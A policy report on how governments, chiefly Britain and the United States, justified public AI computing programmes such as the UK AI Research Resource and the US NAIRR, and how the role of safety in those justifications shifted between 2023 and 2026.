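# How governments justified public AI computing programmes, and what part safety played

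## What is a public compute programme, and what would it mean for safety to figure in one?

A public compute programme uses government money to give chosen groups access to computing power for artificial intelligence. A government may build a supercomputer and let university researchers apply for time on it. It may also buy time from a commercial cloud company and distribute it, or pay part of a start-up's computing bill. Since about 2020, Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, India, Canada and others have started or expanded such programmes. Officials have defended them as good for science, the economy, national independence and people who cannot afford to do AI research, and occasionally for safety.

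"Compute" is the field's word for that processing power. The definition above follows *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, and it defines "public" by who pays. Some campaigners want "public" to mean more. The Mozilla Foundation asks that public AI create shared goods and serve people whom the market neglects, and the think tank Common Wealth wants public ownership. The choice matters because a voucher that a start-up spends with Amazon counts as public if the test is funding, but not if it is ownership.

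### Compute, and who has it

Compute consists of chips, the software that runs them, and the data centres that house, connect and cool them. The most important chip for AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed it to draw video games, but it also suits AI because it does many simple calculations at once.

Large models are expensive because training them takes so much computation. A language model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats. The computation required grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text, and developers have kept increasing both. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks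 these trends, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals.

Public programmes usually award access in GPU-hours, meaning one chip for one hour. A cost formula that Epoch AI uses gives the conversion:

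$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times 3600}$$

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, training Grok 4 would take about 350 million GPU-hours, or four years on ten thousand H100s running continuously.

The compute divide is the gap between the few companies that can pay for this and the universities, small firms and public bodies that cannot. It is fairly new. In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers belonged to the US Department of Energy. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 500 machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the publicly owned share of total performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025. Their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI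 capacity, and companies publicise their machines less readily than governments do, so the real fall may well be steeper.

Governments kept adding computing capacity, but more slowly than companies did. Epoch AI estimates that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. The most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues found, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware for xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion.

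Later figures are even more lopsided. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues counted 50,000 for the whole European Union in March 2025, and even their most generous allowance for machines they missed would raise that to half a million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Output is lopsided too. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, credits industry with 87 notable models in 2025 and academia with one.

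A university without its own chips can rent them from a cloud company, although Pilz and colleagues think that renting more than a few thousand costs too much for most academics, even for short periods. Most people on the poor side of the divide want far fewer than that. Davies and Vipra's interviewees told them that researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs and someone to help run them. Complaints about the divide are therefore of two kinds, that a university cannot train a frontier model and that a doctoral student cannot get eight GPUs next week. A $600 million machine does a lot to help the student but very little to help a university train a frontier model.

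### From weather and warheads to language models

Governments were funding supercomputers long before this problem arose. In the 1970s the US government set up a shared centre for fusion research, which started with a cast-off machine and soon let physicists at distant laboratories log in (NERSC, *50 Years of Supercomputing for Science*). In 1985 the National Science Foundation founded five national centres for academics (Marshall, *The Great U.S. Supercomputer*). Weather services and climate scientists used supercomputers heavily. So did weapons designers, especially after the US committed to a nuclear test ban and needed simulations to judge how its warheads were ageing.

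The language of rivalry also predates the AI era. In *Seeking Solutions* (1991), the Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress that supercomputers were becoming "tools of international competition", and mentioned scientific research and weather forecasting in the same sentence.

Europe put more emphasis on sharing machines across borders, first through a partnership that dates from 2010 and then through EuroHPC, the joint body that the EU and its member states set up in 2018 to buy and run supercomputers. Britain relied on a series of machines in Edinburgh called ARCHER. All these systems had a few big sites, academic and government users, purchasing cycles of five years or more, and general-purpose processors instead of GPUs. ARCHER2 has no GPUs at all, and some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed now think that was the wrong choice.

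Large language models disrupted this arrangement from about 2020. They needed different chips, their builders wanted access on demand, and start-ups now competed with physicists for computing time. Some governments redirected existing bodies towards AI, as the EU did with EuroHPC. Others created new programmes, such as Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Both still allocate time largely on scientific merit, as earlier programmes did.

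### Four ways of providing it

Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four types, drawing on documents, interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, and two roundtables with academics and civil society groups. The interviewees they name include officials at the US National Science Foundation, the British science ministry and EuroHPC, so the typology is good evidence of how designers think but weaker evidence of whether their designs work. They name nobody at a Chinese institution, so their account of China relies on documents and outside specialists.

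General-purpose public machines, such as the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, serve many sciences. Governments can shift their use towards or away from AI as its usefulness becomes clearer, but risk spreading money too thinly. AI machines, such as Britain's AIRR, hold mostly GPUs and come with software and staff for AI work. Buying them means paying a handful of dominant suppliers. Decentralised networks link smaller sites, such as China's city-owned data centres. No country has yet spent very large sums on this approach. With subsidies, the hardware stays privately owned. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved users choose the chips they want and the state pays part of the bill.

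These categories overlap. Davies and Vipra count the NAIRR pilot among the AI machines, but it combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies, so it is also partly a channel for private resources.

The type of programme matters for safety because it determines what a government can control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is well suited to regulation because a supplier can measure how much each user consumes, and can cut off access to chips far more easily than anyone can recall data or a published algorithm. A government that runs its own machine can do both directly, while one that issues vouchers has to work through a cloud company's terms.

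### Five reasons, and four things that go by the name of safety

Five reasons recur in the reviews, laws and strategies:

- Science: researchers can do work, in AI or with its help, that they could not do otherwise.
- Competitiveness: the country's firms and its standing gain against rivals. Britain's slide to 14th in the world supercomputer ranking is the sort of fact that worries ministers.
- Sovereignty: the state can decide for itself how it develops and uses AI, which is close to the definition that Stanford HAI gives.
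- Wider access: more people and institutions get to take part, so the compute divide narrows.
- Safety: AI becomes less likely to do harm.

Sovereignty is the least clearly defined of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a machine may count as "sovereign" because it is located in the country, or only if a domestic organisation also owns it. Both fall well short of independence. Of the 185 government-backed projects indexed in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the projects that build infrastructure.

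A single machine can serve all five aims, so governments seldom have to choose between them when writing a strategy paper, but they do when two groups later want the same GPU-hours. Davies and Vipra see a particular tension between national competitiveness and projects in the public interest. They class AI safety research as public-interest work that may go undone because it does not match commercial priorities.

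The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) tabulates the objectives of public compute in China, the EU, France, India, Britain and the United States. Safety is not among the objectives listed for any of the six, but the briefing includes safety requirements among the conditions commonly placed on users. Both can be true because "safety" has several meanings.

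Safety can be a purpose of a public compute programme, which then sets out to give compute to people who study how AI systems fail and how to control them. It can also mean limits on what users may do, such as a ban on certain work or a duty to test a model before releasing it. It can mean protecting the facility and its data against theft, spying and sabotage. In the loosest sense, it means language about trustworthy or ethical AI, which covers fairness, privacy and openness as well as catastrophic risk, and may not require anyone to change what they do.

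Safety may figure heavily in a programme in one sense and not at all in another. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists four aims of the NAIRR plan: spurring innovation, diversifying talent, improving capacity and advancing trustworthy AI. The fourth aim doesn't show whether any safety researchers would get computing time. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, found that the government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) gave one short paragraph to the novel risks of compute-intensive AI and made no practical recommendations about them. The Review also stressed the security of computing infrastructure, so a search for the word "security" would exaggerate how much AI risk had counted. Its chair had spent three decades in academic AI research, so ignorance of the field cannot explain how little the Review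 said about these risks.

These meanings can also conflict. Treating safety research as a purpose of the programme gives more people access, while limits on use exclude some. Tight security can make it hard for outside researchers to examine a dangerous model.

### Where a reason's weight shows

A crude but serviceable test is to delete safety from a programme's documents and ask what would change. There are three places to look.

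One sign of how much weight a reason carried is the argument in the text. A reason with weight has its own supporting argument and leads to a recommendation, rather than only appearing in a list. This is the weakest of the three signs, because a government can make an argument without acting on it.

Money and reserved capacity are harder to fake than stated aims. EuroHPC sets aside half of its machines' capacity for EU-based researchers and lets member states control the rest, so the split shows how much capacity goes to wider access and how much to national control. The equivalent for safety would be a budget line or a share of GPU-hours reserved for safety research. This test can understate a programme's support for safety, because safety researchers may win a good deal of computing time in open competition even when none is reserved for them.

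Governments also use access rules to protect things they care about. Saudi Arabia subsidises compute only for start-ups that register in the country, and India forbids users to resell what they receive. If governments treated safety the same way, applicants would have to answer a question about it, and someone would have the power to reject them over their answer.

Press releases are not enough to settle any of this. Ministers tend to list many benefits at once. When the UK government announced its compute review in 2022, the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, cited climate modelling, drug discovery and business innovation in one sentence. CNAS warns that its investment totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not reliably separate them. Stanford HAI likewise treats published national AI strategies as evidence of intent,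 not progress. A machine's reported speed also depends on the numerical precision used, since chips work faster on less precise numbers. Governments often quote the low-precision figure, in "AI exaFLOPS".

Government plans for public compute can change soon after they are announced, as they did in Britain. In March 2023 the government promised £900 million for AI compute and an exascale machine, capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second. techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published* led with the sum. By October 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute described the exascale investment as cancelled. Four months later Davies and Vipra described it as paused, and by then ministers had published a new plan promising more compute.

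The table lists the main programmes by starting date. It draws on the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 briefing for the aims of the European, Chinese, British and Indian schemes and of NAIRR.

| Start | Programme | Family | Main stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EuroHPC (EU), with AI factories from 2024 and gigafactories from 2026 | General machines, then AI machines | World-class supercomputing, AI in strategic sectors, European hardware |
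| 2022 | "Eastern Data, Western Computing", alongside city data centres and vouchers (China) | Decentralised network, subsidies | Domestic capability in the face of US export controls |
| 2023 | AI Research Resource (UK) | AI machines | Scientific research, AI innovation |
| 2024 | NAIRR pilot (US) | AI machines, with company contributions | Global AI leadership, research innovation |
| 2024 | IndiaAI Mission (India) | Subsidies | Market development, domestic industry |
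| 2024 | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (Canada) | Public machines and subsidies | Sovereignty, domestic industry |
| 2025 | Genesis Mission (US) | Led by the Department of Energy | Faster scientific discovery through AI |

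## How did Britain justify its AI Research Resource, and what happened to the safety argument?

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) began in 2023 as a remedy for a shortage of chips in British universities. Eight months later ministers were presenting it as a tool for making advanced AI safe, and by 2025 as a source of growth and national independence. As the safety argument faded, the government's own safety body gained firmer access to the machines, going from priority use to a guaranteed allocation.

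### The 2023 Review: a shortage of chips

A panel of five wrote the UK government's Review of the future of compute. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired it. The other members came from techUK, Accenture and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. Ministers had asked them what computing power the country would need over the next decade, how to provide it cost-effectively, and how it could help to make Britain a "Science Superpower". The brief, as the panel describes it, did not cover the risks of AI.

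The panel argued that compute brings large economic and social benefits, that the government could not meet its other ambitions without it, that the market alone would not supply enough, and that Britain was falling behind. The last claim was the easiest to support, because Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and Frontier, the leading American machine, was 56 times as powerful as Britain's best public one.

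The gap was just as plain in AI. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then a standard choice for training large models. One Italian machine, shared with other sciences, had 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400. The panel's most persuasive evidence was a single case from 2020, when researchers at Imperial College London and DeepMind found a way to use neural networks to approximate the equation that governs how molecules behave. The work took 850,000 GPU-hours, and they ran it on a German supercomputer because no British public machine was big enough and renting cloud chips cost too much. The panel had weaker evidence that the shortage was driving researchers out of universities or out of the country, and itself called that evidence anecdotal.

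The panel recommended setting up an AI Research Resource by summer 2023, with at least 3,000 top-grade chips, open to academic and commercial users. It wanted the resource to be able to train large language models, and compared the 3,000 chips with the 384 A100s that French researchers had used for four months to train a model called BLOOM. It also wanted an exascale machine for all the sciences, completed by 2026.

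The panel gave one short paragraph to the risks of letting many more people train large models. It wrote that the government "may wish to consider" how AI research undergoes ethics and safety oversight, since some of that research could be used for harm as well as good. It also made the specific and rather good suggestion that the government could fund research into technical ways of verifying how developers use compute to train and run advanced models. But the box of required actions at the end of the discussion covers chips, datasets and staff, and omits oversight and verification.

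An earlier chapter makes a better safety argument in half a sentence. Academics who lack chips rely on partnerships with companies and lose some of their independence, which the panel noted has "implications for oversight and safety". The panel did not elaborate, but if only companies can afford to run the largest models, then only companies can examine them properly, and public machines would help to change that.

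The panel had received evidence from GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, which stressed the risks of large-scale compute. GovAI asked the Review to support research that scrutinises AI systems, and to encourage "structured access", in which outsiders can study a model under controlled conditions without getting a copy of it. The panel took up structured access in one sentence, about sharing companies' models with selected users. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained that the Review had no adequate strategy for governing compute.

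The panel also wrote that without enough compute Britain "lacks the agency to steer" frontier AI in line with its own values. This argument is partly about safety and partly about power. It makes national capability a precondition for influencing how AI develops, so it supports buying more chips whatever one thinks the risks are. A Labour minister was still using the argument three years later.

The Chancellor's Spring Budget soon included around £900 million for an exascale machine and AIRR, as well as a prize of £1 million a year for AI research, according to the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. AIRR's share of the £900 million was £100 million.

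### Bletchley: machines for making AI safe

On 1 November 2023 the UK government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and tripled AIRR's budget to £300 million. The press release, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, described AIRR as a resource that helps researchers "discover how to make the most advanced models of AI safe", and put "other breakthroughs" second. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, said the investment would cement Britain's place as a world leader in AI safety.

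Britain planned to build Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of £225 million, and to connect it to Dawn, a Cambridge machine with more than 1,000 Intel chips. Together, the two machines would have twice as many chips as the panel had requested.

Ministers also promised the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to the machines. The Taskforce, a government team under Ian Hogarth, studied the dangers of advanced models, including their use to develop bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks. The machines would also support the new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Taskforce. Priority access was a real commitment, because ministers could have got a good headline for the summit without offering it.

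Concern about safety probably helped to decide who used the machines first, but had much less to do with the decision to build them. The government had announced Isambard-AI in September, before the summit, and the stated targets for Dawn were fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling. In the same release, officials said the extra money was meant to "further boost UK AI capabilities". They put no figure on priority access, so nobody outside government could tell how much computing time it meant. They were also issuing the release at a safety summit, where they would have been expected to mention safety whatever their reasons for the spending.

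The Autumn Statement later that month added another £500 million for AIRR, Computer Weekly reported. AIRR's announced budget had grown eightfold since March.

### 2024: Labour withdraws £1.3 billion

Labour won the July 2024 election and in August shelved most of that funding: £800 million for the exascale machine planned for Edinburgh and the extra £500 million for AIRR. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* that the Conservatives had promised the money without ever putting it in the department's budget, and that the new government faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments".

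Andrew Griffith, for the Conservatives, replied that officials had told ministers before the election that the department would probably underspend that year. Both statements could be true, because an underspend in one year does not pay for a machine that takes years to build and run. Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, went further in November, telling a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). By then, the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for it. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called for a long-term vision that could survive a change of ministers.

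Labour cancelled the next stage of AIRR's expansion but not the first £300 million, which The Herald reported the government had already distributed. Work on Isambard-AI and Dawn therefore continued, and safety researchers did not lose the machines on which ministers had promised them priority.

None of the critics in the BBC's story on the cuts said that safety research would suffer, although ministers had said nine months earlier that it would come first. One entrepreneur wrote that the decision would push founders to the United States. Sue Daley of techUK, who had sat on the Review's panel, told the BBC that Britain would "lose out against our peers". The university's description of the lost machine mentioned drug discovery, climate change and astrophysics. One news story is a small sample, but if support for the programme had depended on safety, one would expect somebody to have mentioned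 it when £500 million was cut.

### 2025: from the Action Plan to the Roadmap

Just before news of the cuts broke, DSIT had asked Matt Clifford, an organiser of the Bletchley summit, to draw up what became the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, links the Plan to a £1 billion commitment to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. The Plan also introduced the Sovereign AI Unit, a government team that would soon have up to £500 million to support British AI companies. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI).

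Twentyfold growth over five years is a factor of 1.8 a year, almost exactly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates that public machines worldwide have already been growing. If companies keep up the faster pace that Epoch AI found for them, their capacity will grow more than 140-fold in the same five years.

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out the details in July. The government would spend up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. Up to £750 million would pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Within a year of the cuts, Labour had promised Edinburgh nearly all the money it had lost, and AIRR about twice what it had lost. The expansion would combine purpose-built supercomputers with time on commercial clouds, and private partners might design, build or run some of the machines.

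In his foreword, Kyle gives three reasons for the programme: scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness and sovereign capability. DSIT defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", by directing compute to national priorities and protecting sensitive data. It rejected isolation and self-sufficiency. In practice, this meant that the machines had to be in Britain and serve British goals, but the hardware could be foreign. Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel supplied the 2025 machines, so a foreign supplier or a foreign government's export rules could still delay the next one.

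The Roadmap also changed how the government would share out time. DSIT complained that British facilities had cared too much about keeping machines busy and too little about results. It set out five principles for AIRR:

- Back the projects that matter most to national priorities.
- Prefer large, transformative programmes to small ones.
- Decide quickly.
- Let anyone apply, but don't spread capacity thinly, and favour credible plans with clear outcomes.
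- Redirect the machines in a crisis, such as a public health threat or a security emergency.

Safety research does not appear in any of these principles or in DSIT's examples of the science it wanted to support, which range from fusion and new materials to medicine and quantum technology. A project on AI safety could still satisfy most of the principles, and an emergency involving a dangerous model would presumably count as a crisis. But the principles also favour work that will "grow the economy", and applicants could seldom demonstrate that safety research does this.

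DSIT dealt with safety separately, in the fifth of the Roadmap's ten actions, which guarantees "dedicated compute access" to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. AISI is to use its capacity to evaluate models, attack them in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), and analyse the risks of the most advanced systems. DSIT argues that AISI needs machines it can rely on because it has to work independently and at scale, in a trusted environment. AISI and the Unit each decide how to use their own capacity.

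This goes further than anything in the Review or the Bletchley announcement, and it has a proper argument behind it. But DSIT did not specify a number of GPU-hours or a percentage of the machine, and it set no minimum. The Roadmap is also a policy paper, not a law, so ministers can abandon it, as they did in 2024 when they shelved the exascale supercomputer planned for the University of Edinburgh.

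### The same machines, described three times

The table compares the Review, the Bletchley announcement, and the Roadmap together with its press release, the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*.

| | March 2023 | November 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of AI compute | Keep British AI research competitive | Make advanced models safe, and help other research | Growth, better public services, scientific breakthroughs |
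| Danger to avoid | Falling behind other countries | Bioweapons and cyberattacks | Relying on foreign computing power |
| What success looks like | An "AI superpower" | A "world-leader in AI safety" | An "AI maker rather than an AI taker" |
| Who gets favoured access | Nobody in particular; regular calls for ambitious projects | The Frontier AI Taskforce | Projects that serve national priorities; separate capacity for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit |
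| Safety work | Oversight and verification, as things to consider | Testing the safety features of advanced models | AISI's evaluations, red-teaming and risk analysis |

Over the whole period, Britain's emphasis on safety in November 2023 looks like a brief departure. It began when Britain was hosting a safety summit and ended before the next big spending decision. The 2025 Roadmap gives reasons close to those in the Review of March 2023, with more about sovereignty and less about academics. Someone who compares the Roadmap only with Bletchley will see a retreat from safety instead.

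The two press releases are the fairest comparison because both promoted the same resource and officials wrote both to impress. In July 2025 Kyle switched on Isambard-AI, the machine that had been the centrepiece at Bletchley. Officials illustrated its value with an AI model that reads prostate scans and a system that searches 68 million chemical combinations for cleaner industrial reactions. They said projects supporting economic growth and the National Health Service would get priority. They mentioned the Sovereign AI Unit several times but never mentioned AISI, even though the Roadmap they were promoting guaranteed capacity to both.

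The Roadmap mentions AI safety in Action 5 and in one other place, where DSIT lists it alongside climate science and life sciences as a field that depends on collaboration. DSIT did not take up the Review's suggestion of research into verifying how developers use compute, although the government was about to spend £1 billion on its own machines, which would have been an excellent place to try it.

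### 2026: buying chips to build an industry

The government soon gave sovereignty a more commercial meaning. In July 2025 DSIT had defined it as the ability to act independently. That December, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall (2025), replied by letter to MPs who had asked how she defined sovereign AI capability and how she would track it. She wrote that it meant ensuring that Britain "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI", and that it had to help British companies grow and compete. The two definitions differ, since a country can have successful AI companies that it cannot direct, or full control of a public computer that brings no commercial gain. Asked about tracking, Kendall listed programmes and sums, including £250 million for free compute for British researchers and start-ups, but offered no measure of sovereignty.

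Ministers announced the next purchase in January 2026, a modest £36 million to make AIRR's Cambridge capacity six times larger by the spring. According to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, the upgrade would help doctors spot diseases earlier, cut waiting times and improve climate models. Dawn had already supported more than 350 projects. The new chips came from AMD, which gave officials another argument, that a public resource with several suppliers is less exposed to trouble at any one of them.

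The larger decision was June's £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. Its main item, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, is a £750 million supercomputer that will join AIRR in 2030. Of that money, £400 million will buy new kinds of chip, especially chips for running models after training. This includes a £150 million advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if a company can make one that meets an agreed standard, so that start-ups can raise money knowing they may have a customer. Another £120 million will help companies develop and test new designs.

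The government called the £750 million new, but the Roadmap had already provisionally allocated about £750 million for expanding AIRR from 2027, so the money may have been planned before the machine was. The Edinburgh supercomputer is a separate project that also costs £750 million. DSIT had expected it to come online in early 2027, but in June 2026 the government was still preparing to invite bids. Suppliers had told the Review's panel that an exascale machine takes around 18 months from contract to operation. If Edinburgh's takes as long, 2028 is a more plausible date.

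By this stage AIRR was meant to create a market for British chips as well as provide computing time. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) described the prime minister's strategy as support for home-grown start-ups. The two purposes can conflict, because researchers want predictable chips with mature software, which companies that have never sold a chip can seldom offer. However, the government requires the new hardware to outperform the current state of the art, and if companies manage that, users should benefit too.

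The Hardware Plan includes an £18 million hardware security programme to protect the equipment. The June release does not mention AISI. It includes a promise to double the AIRR compute available to companies backed by Sovereign AI, which opened as an investment fund in April.

Ministers still spoke about risk. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, Kendall described dangers to national security, jobs, equality and democracy. She listed AISI among the country's strengths, along with its data, language and the rule of law. She told people who wanted to stop AI that Britain could either shape the technology according to its own values or live at its mercy. She then noted that five companies control most of the world's AI compute, and concluded that the country needed more sovereign control.

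Kendall was repeating the Review's steering argument more forcefully. The argument has some merit, because a government with no machines and no experts would struggle to test a model or bargain with the company that made it. But a promise to buy chips from British start-ups gives Britain income and perhaps leverage over supply chains, which is far from any influence over how an American or Chinese company trains its next model, and Kendall did not explain how one would lead to the other. AISI's testing is a much more direct route to that influence, but neither the January nor the June release gave AISI anything new.

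Andy Burnham's government, which replaced Keir Starmer's in 2026, has so far carried out the plan. It moved science into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which in December announced purchases under the market commitment in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported that the contracts, worth £146.8 million, go to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will become part of AIRR. Ministers expect 450 jobs to follow. A day later, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months* (2026) said the spending was meant to "reindustrialise Britain".

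### What the government counted as a benefit

When a finance ministry decides whether a computer is worth the money, someone has to list the benefits and put a value on them, and a benefit left off the list is unlikely to affect the decision.

The Review's panel relied on appraisals of earlier machines. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, had spent £466 million on supercomputing and expected £3 billion to £9.1 billion in return, or between £6.50 and £19.50 for each pound. The ratio was 9 for the Met Office's weather machine and 12.1 for Cambridge-1, Nvidia's own machine. Neither ratio matches the costs and benefits printed beside it, which would give about 11.5 and 8.3, but the original appraisals may have discounted future years or counted other costs. The research council's benefits included the effects of research on national output, gains to industry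 and the value of training people, but not AI safety. Those benefits were sensible to count for machines that simulate weather and materials, but they are a poor guide to what AI chips will yield.

The Roadmap came with an evidence annex, also by DSIT (2025). It has chapters on demand, supply and the environment, but none that weighs costs against benefits. DSIT argues that government should act because the market provides too little compute for research. An Nvidia H100 chip can cost £36,000, and researchers had asked for several times the computing time available on one public AI cluster. DSIT's best example is RETFound, a model that detects eye disease. Its developers had only 8 to 16 chips, so they shrank their retinal images from 1,000 pixels across to 128.

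DSIT's description of compute as a public good isn't quite right, because economists use that term for things one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else, and two people cannot use the same GPU-hour. The findings from research that uses compute fit the definition much better. Knowledge of how AI models fail fits it especially well, because everybody gains from it and no single company can capture the gain, so companies will tend to produce too little. DSIT could have used this standard economic argument to justify paying for safety research, but it illustrated the value of research compute with eye scans, fertility treatment, automated chemistry, heart disease and lung tumours.

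The annex also shows why outsiders should check official numbers. The original version of DSIT (2025) estimated that British AI compute would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, less than 0.05 per cent of national emissions. A later version raised the estimate to between 34 and 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of national emissions. Its yearly average is about a hundred times the first estimate.

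Evaluations of the machines themselves appeared in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises three reports that the government had commissioned. One puts the return on public AI compute at £6 for every pound spent, which would be an excellent return if it held. It is lower than any of the ratios in the 2023 Review and the £8 that Kendall gave as the long-run return on public research in general, though the methods may differ.

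The consultants London Economics evaluated AIRR's first phase and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable". They found 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, and most thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access. Users who received free computing time are likely to view it favourably, so their answers are weak evidence on whether the same money would have done more elsewhere. The consultants also cited the world rankings, where Isambard-AI was 11th in November 2025. Salmon notes that it had fallen to 15th a year later. Because rankings change with each new list, they can support the case for a machine only temporarily.

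The third report, by the consultancy Technopolis, predicts that Britain's demand for AI compute will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of current demand for advanced compute. Both estimates look doubtful. Even 33 billion hours would keep nearly four million H100s running all year, more than twice as many as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Fifteen per cent of that demand would be about five billion hours a year, while 6,000 chips like those in AIRR's first two machines can supply roughly 50 million. Technopolis relied on a survey that it acknowledges probably over-represents users of national machines.

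Salmon's summary lists the benefits as economic returns, new products, skills and partnerships. Kendall's letter has a similar list for research spending in general: patents, publications, citations, private investment, productivity and jobs. She also promised to measure trust in technology, but by tracking online safety rules and cyber attacks. If AISI found a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer fixed it before release, the computing time would look wasted on these measures because it produced no patent and no job.

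### Displaced, or guaranteed?

In ministers' statements, growth and sovereignty largely replaced safety as the case for public compute. Ministers led with safety in November 2023, but did not give it as a reason in the releases of July 2025, January 2026 and June 2026. There was little safety argument to replace, however, because safety had barely figured in the Review that created AIRR.

Action 5 guarantees AISI dedicated computing capacity, although the amount is unknown. AISI therefore does not have to compete for access under principles that favour economic growth, and governments of both parties have now given the same small group of safety researchers special access. This supports a more hopeful account in which safety went from rhetoric to guaranteed capacity, although the Taskforce's priority access in 2023 was already more than rhetoric. Dedicated capacity is easier to plan around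 than priority access, but it also has a ceiling, which priority access may not have had.

The size of AISI's guaranteed share of compute will matter more as AIRR nears capacity. London Economics found that AIRR could meet demand in its first phase, but that new allocations, especially those to Sovereign AI's companies, were starting to strain it. In 2025 the government guaranteed compute to AISI and Sovereign AI in the same sentence. A year later it issued a press release about doubling the compute for Sovereign AI's companies, but announced no such increase for AISI.

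Safety researchers outside government have the clearest grounds for complaint. At Bletchley, ministers said that both the Taskforce and "leading British researchers" would use the machines to study the safety of advanced models, but the 2025 guarantee covers only AISI. Unless AISI shares some of its computing time, a university group studying whether language models deceive their users has to apply alongside teams working on cancer scans and new materials, under principles written with those teams in mind.

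## How did the United States argue for a national AI research resource, and how did the case change after 2024?

The first official case for public AI compute in the United States was about access to research. In 2023, a government task force argued that concentrated computing power was shutting most researchers out of AI, and that AI was becoming more biased and less inventive as a result. Donald Trump's administration, in office since January 2025, kept the programme but mostly replaced that argument with appeals to scientific discovery and American leadership. Congress has not provided the task force's proposed $2.6 billion under either Joe Biden or Trump.

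### Twelve people and a question from Congress

Congress started the process with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The Act required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, to set up a task force with the White House science office. The task force had to decide whether a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable, and draw up a plan for one. Congress defined NAIRR as a system that would give researchers and students computing power, datasets prepared for AI, educational tools and technical support.

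The Task Force began work in June 2021 with twelve members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. Over 18 months it held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Its membership made it unlikely to reject shared computing. Members included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI; the head of the Texas Advanced Computing Center; and a vice president of Google's cloud business, which sells computing time of the kind the plan would buy.

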